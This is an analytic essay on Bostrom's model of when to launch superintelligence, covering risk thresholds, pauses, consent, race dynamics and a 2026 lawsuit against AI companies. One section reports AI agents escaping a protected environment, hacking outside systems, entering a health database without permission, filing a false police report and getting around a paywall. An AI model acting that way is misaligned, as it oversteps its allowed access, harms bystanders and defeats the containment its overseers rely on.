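A 3% discount rate for impatience is high. The British Treasury uses 0.5%, which would raise the risk threshold from 44% to 81%. However, Bostrom also assumes low risk aversion, which makes the threshold higher. Someone with that level of risk aversion would bet their remaining life on doubling it if they had a 60% chance of winning. Someone who wanted a 90% chance would have a risk threshold of only about 42%, even with 1,400 years to gain and no discounting. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the picture, but this seems true only of people who are more willing to gamble with their lives than many of us are.

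### When to launch

A patient who would accept a 97% risk if today were the last chance to operate should wait if a much better surgeon is arriving next month. Bostrom therefore asks how long people should wait for AI to become safer.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and safety research reduces it at a steady rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Until launch, people die at a yearly rate *m*₀, which is 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch, they die at a rate *m*₁, which is 1/1,400. The launch date that gives the most expected years of life is

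*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. In other words, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work removes more danger than another year of ordinary deaths adds. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
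|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best wait is short when safety research is very fast, because the research soon removes most of the risk. It can also be short when research is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little. A long wait makes sense only when the initial risk is high and progress is somewhere in between. Even at the best time to launch, the risk can be substantial. If it falls by 10% a year, that time comes when the risk reaches about 19%, however high it was at first.

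Discounting usually lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the centuries people hope to gain. At a 3% discount rate, someone who starts with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait 2.6 years instead of eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. But if life after the launch would be twice as good, impatient people also want to reach it sooner, and the 11.3-year wait falls to 6.7 years. Bostrom finds that risk aversion also lengthens the wait, though it only slightly lowers the risk at which people should launch.

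The model overstates deaths in the first years of waiting by a factor of more than three. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year does give people 40 more years on average, but it implies about 205 million deaths next year. The real number is about 62 million, because most people are young or middle-aged and will die much later. With the real death rate, adjusted to rise as today's population ages, the recommended risk at launch falls from 19% to about 7%. If the risk starts at 20%, the recommended wait increases from eight months to about ten years.

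### A short pause before deployment

In his more elaborate models, Bostrom divides the wait into two parts: the time until developers can build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which can do any intellectual work that people can), and any pause between then and its wide release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers will have the real system to study and can use it to help them. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fairly rapid progress for perhaps another year, then slower progress once researchers have solved the easier problems.

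If that is right, a month of waiting improves safety most near the end. Under a wide range of assumptions, the best pause lasts a few months to a few years. In some cases, it is worth speeding up the first part to reach this productive period sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom also considers a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and has to test it. In this model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. The tests can identify a terrible system, which fails repeatedly, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The developer should therefore not fix a launch date in advance, but launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

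This plan's weakness is that the hurrying comes before the pause. Bostrom suggests that a leading developer could use up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, but he puts the current lead at a few months at most. If nobody pauses at the end, people will have reached the danger sooner without the safety that was supposed to justify hurrying.

Bostrom's analysis covers only people alive today and leaves future generations to later work. He writes that it "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He has since told critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a better view. It is therefore a mistake to quote the 97% figure as his advice on AI policy.

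Bostrom's doubts about pauses are mostly practical. A pause that comes too early may make people less willing to pause again when it matters. If governments exempt military work, AI development may move into secret programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. Strict worldwide enforcement could avoid some of these problems, but it might encourage totalitarian government or turn a temporary ban into a permanent one. Bostrom is more favourable to limited agreements. For example, if American and Chinese developers were equally advanced, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest computing centres were idle.

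The argument depends heavily on the danger of a permanent ban. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) claims that AI progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to a long slump. If any pause would last forever, the choice would be now or never, and the high thresholds in the first table would apply. But a slump could end. Computers would keep improving, as wolajacy accepts, and investors have returned to AI after earlier slumps.

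Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, argues for a different targeted pause, in which AI companies would stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence, and the companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own systems going wrong. Christiano reportedly sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

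If a disaster in Christiano's sense killed everyone, which it might not, a 50% risk would fall between the 33% and 97% thresholds. Whether people should prefer that risk to never having superintelligence would then depend on how much life they stood to gain. But even with 1,400 years to gain, the best choice under Bostrom's formula would be to wait if safety research was making reasonable progress. The wait would be about nine years if the risk fell by 10% a year, and about four if it halved each year.

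### Is everyone a patient?

Bostrom's basic model treats the whole world as one surgical patient. Everyone alive faces the same chance of death, and everyone who survives gets the same 1,400 years of life. Unlike in the invented case, the people at risk are also the people who might gain, so weighing one person's loss against another's gain seems unnecessary.

That is an assumption about who will get the treatments. If only one person in ten got them and the rest lived out their usual 40 remaining years, survivors would live another 176 years on average, and the risk threshold based on that average would be 77%. But nine people in ten would have nothing to gain, so their threshold would be zero. An official who used the average would be weighing some people's gains against other people's losses after all.

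Bostrom sets aside most questions about who gets what, except those about timing. But he argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain. This follows only if the treatments reach them. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post asked why they would, given that people still die of curable diseases because they can't pay for treatment. Defenders can reply that AI might make treatments much cheaper, or that governments could guarantee access.

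Even with equal access, people of different ages would face different odds, and none of them has agreed to the operation as a patient would. Failure is also worse than in surgery, because a patient's children survive a failed operation but would die in a failed launch. Many people would turn down the gamble for that reason, even if it raised their own life expectancy. Bostrom replies that concern for the young favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. That is a fair answer about relatives, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue.

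The basic model also includes only two outcomes, long life and immediate death. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which could make even higher risks acceptable. But survivors might live under a tyrant who controls the AI, or in conditions worse than death, and including those possibilities could lower the acceptable level of risk.

### How fast could AI produce treatments?

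Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the best tests so far of how much AI can speed up drug development. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the protein the drug acts on and then to design the drug itself, which took about 18 months once it had the protein. It began testing the drug in people around the end of 2021. In September 2026 it announced that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Testing in people would then have taken about eight years, several times as long as finding the drug.

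More effective drugs could shorten the trials. If a drug works twice as well, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect the effect, and Amodei has argued that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. But small trials can miss rare injuries like those that practolol caused, and it would take decades to confirm that a treatment for ageing adds decades of life.

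Commenters on the Planned Obsolescence post disagreed about whether AI could avoid this bottleneck. One pointed to the COVID-19 vaccines, which took far longer to test and distribute than to design. Another replied that advanced AI might predict a drug's effects so reliably that human trials became unnecessary, and could help factories work much faster. This may happen eventually, but regulators would first need evidence that the predictions were right, much of it from trials.

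*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses the same point to argue for an early launch. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI will soon cut death rates, because new treatments must pass trials and then reach people around the world. Yet in his models the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence is launched successfully. If the treatments took ten years to arrive, the 97% threshold would fall only to 96%, because ten years is so short compared with 1,400. The same delay would lower the threshold from 44% to 31% with a 3% discount rate, and from 33% to 28% with a gain of only 20 years.

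The delay weakens Barnett's claim that an AI able to kill everyone could also cure everyone. It might be able to do both, but curing people would take longer because treatments need clinical trials, while a deadly virus could be released without them.

Someone concerned mainly with how many people die each day could also try to speed up clinical trials. That would bring forward the benefits of every new drug, including those that AI has already found, and much of the added risk would fall on patients who had accepted it.

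### Which benefits need the riskiest systems?

Preventing some of the deaths in the daily total doesn't require new technology. About five million children die each year before their fifth birthday, or nearly 14,000 a day, mostly from causes that richer countries already prevent. Specialised AI can produce better drugs for particular diseases, as it did with rentosertib. Waymo's cars prevent injuries using software built only for driving. Slowing the development of the most powerful general systems need not delay any of these benefits.

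Barnett expects specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to do much less for health than general AI that can replace human workers in many jobs. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also depended on other industries, including one that could supply liquid helium. Curing cancer or reversing ageing may need equally broad progress. In his view, the same abilities make general AI both useful and dangerous, so removing the danger would also remove some of the benefit.

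He is probably right that specialised tools can't do everything, and they aren't always safe either. An AI as good at designing viruses as current models are at writing text could be extremely dangerous. But his argument doesn't show that all the benefits depend on the riskiest systems. Developers could also use the general models they already have to improve research, trials and hospitals while they work out how to make stronger models safe.

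As with the Zika proposal, only the benefit beyond what safer options would provide counts. Suppose superintelligence would give people 20 more years, but narrower tools would provide 10 of those years anyway. The choice is then between 60 years with the danger and 50 without it, and the risk threshold falls from 33% to about 17%. Safer alternatives matter much less if superintelligence would give people 1,400 years and nothing else would give them nearly as many. The case for accepting a very high risk therefore depends almost entirely on ending ageing, the benefit for which there is least evidence.

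Bostrom recognises that a safer way to slow ageing would change his answer. If doctors became confident that within five years they could slow age-related decline by 90%, someone could wait 50 years for safer AI with no more risk of dying than they would face in ten years today. The treatment might come from specialised AI, limited uses of AGI or ordinary medical research. People who want to avoid both the deaths from delay and the danger of superintelligence therefore have a strong reason to fund research on ageing now.

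## Who would bear the risk of faster AI without gaining from it, and have they agreed?

The average person in Bostrom's models has 40 years left to live and is certain to get the new treatments if superintelligence goes well. Real people differ in both respects. Suppose someone has *L*₀ years left without superintelligence and would have *L*₁ years with its treatments, but has only a probability *p* of getting them. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises that person's life expectancy if the chance of failure is below

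1 − *L*₀ / (*p* × *L*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *L*₀)

The expression in brackets is the number of years the person can expect to live after a successful launch. The table gives the resulting risk thresholds if the treatments add 20 years.

| Person | Years left now | Certain of treatment | Even chance | 1 in 10 chance | No chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 70 | 22% | 12.5% | 3% | 0% |
| Average person | 40 | 33% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
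| 80-year-old | 8 | 71% | 56% | 20% | 0% |

Someone with no chance of treatment is worse off at any level of risk. Among people certain to be treated, the old should accept far more risk than the young, because an 80-year-old risks losing eight years to gain 20, while a child risks losing 70 for the same gain. A grandmother could therefore accept a 50% risk that her granddaughter would reject, even if they agreed on all the facts.

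If the treatments gave people 1,400 years, age would hardly matter. The child's threshold would be 95% and the 80-year-old's 99%. Access would also matter less, but an average person with a 1 in 100 chance of treatment would have a threshold of about 25%, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance only about 3%.

Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). He may not have meant that everyone would die, but if he did, and the treatments added 20 years of life, the gamble would be worthwhile for an average person certain to be treated. It would not be worthwhile for any child, or for an average person with only an even chance of treatment.

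The argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depends heavily on everyone sharing the gamble. In a footnote, Bostrom writes that his probability of disaster could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch kills. A launch that was certain to kill 30% of people and gave the rest 20 more years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, yet hardly anyone would allow it. A defender can answer that killing some people to benefit others is different from a gamble in which everyone faces the same danger for the same possible benefit. That is a good answer if everyone can benefit, but people who will never get the treatments would be risking their lives entirely for others.

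### Would the worst off want speed?

Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person. He argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick can't wait for the risk to fall. A prioritarian government, which gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, should therefore launch sooner than one that weighs everyone's interests equally.

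Bostrom thinks it makes more sense to judge who is worst off by the years people have left, or by the total length of their lives, than by the years they have already lived. On that last measure, the old would not obviously be worse off than the young, since they have already had long lives. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a therapy that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived less so far. By either of the measures Bostrom prefers, he argues, giving priority to the worst off in rich countries favours speed.

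Bostrom also considers the view that a life is full at about 70 and that more years add little. This would favour waiting, since old people would gain little from a successful launch of superintelligence, while young people would lose the most if it failed. He replies that old age seems unappealing mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

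That study also counts against part of his argument. If very sick people value a year of their present lives at eleven-twelfths of a healthy year or more, they have almost as much to lose per year as anyone else. They have less to lose overall mainly because they have fewer years left, which the thresholds in the table already reflect.

Bostrom also measures who is worst off by how people would fare without superintelligence. If a launch failed, the children it killed would have the shortest lives. A prioritarian who cares about how lives actually turn out would give great weight to a child who died at five, which favours caution.

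The argument is weaker still for the poor. Bostrom thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich countries, though he notes that their younger average age narrows the gap. Suppose a poor person has 30 years left and a richer one has 40. If both were certain of 20 more years, their thresholds for acceptable risk would be 40% and 33%, as Bostrom's argument predicts. But if only the richer person were certain of treatment, the poor person should be more cautious whenever their own chance of getting it was below 75%. If the poor person had 38 years left, they should be more cautious at any chance below 95%. A small inequality in access can therefore outweigh the small difference in life expectancy that the argument relies on.

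Bostrom's paper doesn't cover whether citizens of the leading country would benefit more than others. He could reply that superintelligence would also make food, housing and energy cheaper, so poor people would gain even without the treatments. They might, but only if the cheaper goods reached them, and many of the poorest people today still lack electricity.

The sick may also die before treatments arrive. If treatments take ten years, an 80-year-old might have a 30% chance of living to see them, which lowers her threshold from 71% to 43%. A patient with six months to live would almost certainly die first, so she should not be counted among the people an early launch would rescue, even though she has very little to lose from it.

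### Harm that has already reached bystanders

AI development is already harming people outside the companies doing it. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company's online platform. OpenAI didn't find out for days, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four nonprofit groups filed that November. The groups also cite news reports of other incidents that came to light in September and October. AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database without permission, and sent the Philadelphia police a false report. One also got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

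The harm in these cases was mostly to data, computer systems and other people's time, so it was tiny compared with the deaths that both sides of the debate are trying to prevent. But the library and the police department were bystanders, like the neighbours of a Zika volunteer. They had no part in the work and no warning of it. Some of their staff may one day benefit from a drug that AI helps to find, but that doesn't justify the intrusions, because better containment would have protected them without setting medical research back much. The same objection applies to Uber's test in Arizona.

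These incidents are also evidence about larger risks. If a company can't keep its experiments away from a university library, outsiders have little reason to trust its promise to contain a more capable system. The company also couldn't compensate them for a disaster. As the nonprofits point out, Anthropic told investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

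### Has anyone agreed?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines riding in a taxi with two family members when a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver asks whether to jump it. This would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who at the time was deciding whether to release a new model, GPT-5. He grants that a useful AI model is worth far more than five minutes. But far more lives are also at stake, nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, and Altman, unlike the driver, has not asked the people he may be putting at risk.

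Häggström doesn't think every risk needs permission. He wouldn't object if a driver suggested a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of a fatal crash. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of human extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one model at a time, because if each new model carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Aaronson's figure makes sense only as a limit on AI development as a whole, which no single company controls.

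Häggström rejects requiring every person's consent, since giving each person a veto would stop every large engineering project. He asks instead for democratic consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He wrote that neither condition held in 2025.

In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He also doubts that people want what Bostrom's models assume they want. He suggests that an average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. Many people also care about future generations, whom Bostrom leaves out. Launching superintelligence on people's behalf because a model shows that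 they would gain is a kind of paternalism.

Bostrom partly answers this by saying that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and calculating life expectancy doesn't imply that anyone may act on the result without asking the people at risk. Häggström expects an answer like this. He calls the passage in which Bostrom defers the question of future generations to later work a "deniability clause", and thinks a philosopher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. That seems too harsh, since people need to know what they stand to gain or lose before they can give informed consent, and Bostrom's models help with that. But Bostrom's comparison with surgery supports Häggström on the main point, because a surgeon who has worked out that an operation is a good bet for the patient still has to ask for the patient's consent.

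A more serious objection to Häggström is that nobody has asked dying patients whether they consent to a delay. If a government bans superintelligence when a billion people would rather take the risk, it overrides them too, much as Flanigan says drug regulators override patients. But those people could take an experimental drug without endangering anyone else, while launching a superintelligence would also endanger people who haven't agreed to it. The billion can consent only to their own share of the risk, so their claim to go ahead without asking others is weaker than the government's claim to delay without asking them.

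A world vote would probably also be more cautious than a decision based on everyone's average prospects, because the result would depend on what most people expected for themselves. If only one person in ten would get treatments that gave them 1,400 years of life, an official who used the average would accept a risk of up to 77%. Nine in ten voters would reject a launch at any risk if people already knew who would get the treatments, though all of them might accept a fairly high risk if nobody knew. Governments could win more support by guaranteeing access beforehand, if people believed the guarantee.

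No such vote is expected. Americans held midterm elections in November 2026, and the Democrats who won back control of Congress have stressed the need to regulate AI, ABC News reported. That is closer to what Häggström wanted than anything that happened in 2025. But a general election settles many issues at once, and only about one in 24 of the world's people lives in the United States.

Surveys give some idea of whether people might agree to the risk if asked. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. If treatment would add 20 years of life, an average person with less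 than about a 22% chance of receiving it should not accept a 10% risk.

Members of the public have less expertise, but they are the ones who haven't consented. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and reported that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. A campaign group's poll is weak evidence about exact numbers, and people may change their minds as they learn more. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public has tacitly agreed. People do use AI products willingly, but using a chatbot doesn't mean accepting a risk of extinction from its successors, either for oneself or for people who don't use AI.

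Even some of the people with the most to gain from faster AI development don't want it. The computer scientist Emma Pierson, who has a personal stake in finding cures for cancer, wrote in a 2026 essay that she would prefer slower development. Another patient might reasonably decide the opposite, but Pierson's essay shows why an official can't infer a patient's consent from her diagnosis.

### Would rivals build it anyway?

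Some people who take the danger seriously still think careful companies should keep building. In late 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander criticised a position he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Its supporters say companies worried about AI risk should stop work even if their rivals continue, and that worried employees should resign.

Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. Under Plan C, the fallback, the companies most concerned about safety try to build a lead over the others and then use that lead to make their systems safe. If those companies stop now, the least careful ones will develop advanced AI first.

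Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a pause may fail and that the world needs a fallback, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks building something that might kill everyone is "deontologically evil", meaning wrong whatever good comes of it. He says he isn't a deontologist, so he doesn't rest his whole case on this. He also expects that people who resign and explain why would help bring about a pause, and that moderate forms of SURA would probably improve even the fallback plan.

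If "might kill everyone" covered any chance, however small, the problem of paralysis would return and nobody could build anything. Mowshowitz's principle is plausible when the chance is substantial, so people who accept it can still disagree about whether the risk from AI is large enough for it to apply. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, for instance, the economics blogger Decker (2026) sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. His post carries an advertisement for Mechanize, the AI company that Barnett co-founded, though Decker says his views are independent of his sponsor.

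The defence that rivals would build superintelligence anyway is unusual because it could justify the risk even to people who would not share in the benefits. Suppose a careful company's superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone and a careless rival's would have a 30% chance. If the rival is certain to succeed unless the careful company builds it first, the careful company lowers everyone's risk by ten percentage points by doing so, including that of people who will never get the treatments.

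But the defence works only if the rival is very likely to go ahead. If there is an even chance that the rival would also stop, or that governments would make it stop, the risk without the careful company is only 15%, so building raises everyone's risk by five percentage points. On these numbers, building reduces the risk only if the chance that the rival carries on is above two-thirds, or higher still if the company's own progress makes the rival hurry.

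Every company in the race can also use this defence. Each may be right that its rivals would have built the same thing, yet together they create a danger that none of them would face if they all stopped. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar complaint in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks Plan C is in practice the same as a crude race for national dominance, since in both cases people who believe they are the good guys hurry to get there first. He prefers the rule of treating others in a way that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

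Alexander replied that he too wants a bargain, but that when bargaining fails, the better side shouldn't have to surrender. He wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this reply and offers a different comparison. In it, drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government, so a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government broke up the cartels' plot, it would be unlikely to reward the citizens for plotting to overthrow it too.

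The Ukrainian army differs from an AI company because an elected government sent it to fight, while no electorate has asked an AI company to run this risk. In Pace's example, the government is strong enough to stop both groups, but Alexander's argument is about what to do when nobody can. If nobody can control the careless rival, Pace's example doesn't show that the careful company should stop.

A leading AI company could find out whether its rivals would join a pause by trying one. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander has attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In the better version, the company stops its research into more capable systems, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes if nobody else pauses. Decker's objection would still apply during the pause. He thinks leading companies can take safety measures only because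 they are ahead, and that if they paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Since the current lead is only a few months, a trial pause would have to be short. But a company that says it is racing only because others are should be willing to give up some of its lead to find out whether they would stop too.

### The lawsuit against five AI companies

On 12 November 2026, the four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from autonomously directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

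Nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.

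The legal basis affects whether a judge would have to weigh harm against benefit. If a practice breaks another law, its usefulness generally doesn't excuse it. But in one test for unfair practices, California courts have compared the harm to a practice's victims with its usefulness. Under that test, the companies could cite the cures and other benefits they expect, and the judge would have to decide how much an uncertain future benefit to some people counts against a danger to others.

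To show harm, the nonprofits rely heavily on the executives' own words, including Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They also argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm, and that no other industry is allowed to treat its unsafe products as inevitable. If a court agreed, the companies could not defend themselves by saying that rivals would build the same systems.

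The recent intrusions may help the nonprofits' case more than the forecasts of extinction. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) considers the nonprofits' claims about threats to human existence speculative, but finds their evidence that AI systems get around safety controls credible. A judge could accept that evidence and order better containment without banning more capable systems.

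Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they themselves have lost money or property. The nonprofits therefore say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. A person whose only complaint is that the companies are putting their life at risk could not sue under it, however large the risk.

In September, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down AI and had made their subscriptions less valuable as a result (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The subscribers say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation.

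In mid-November, the day after the nonprofits filed their case, Bot Mutiny reported that no court had ruled on their claims and no company had filed a response.
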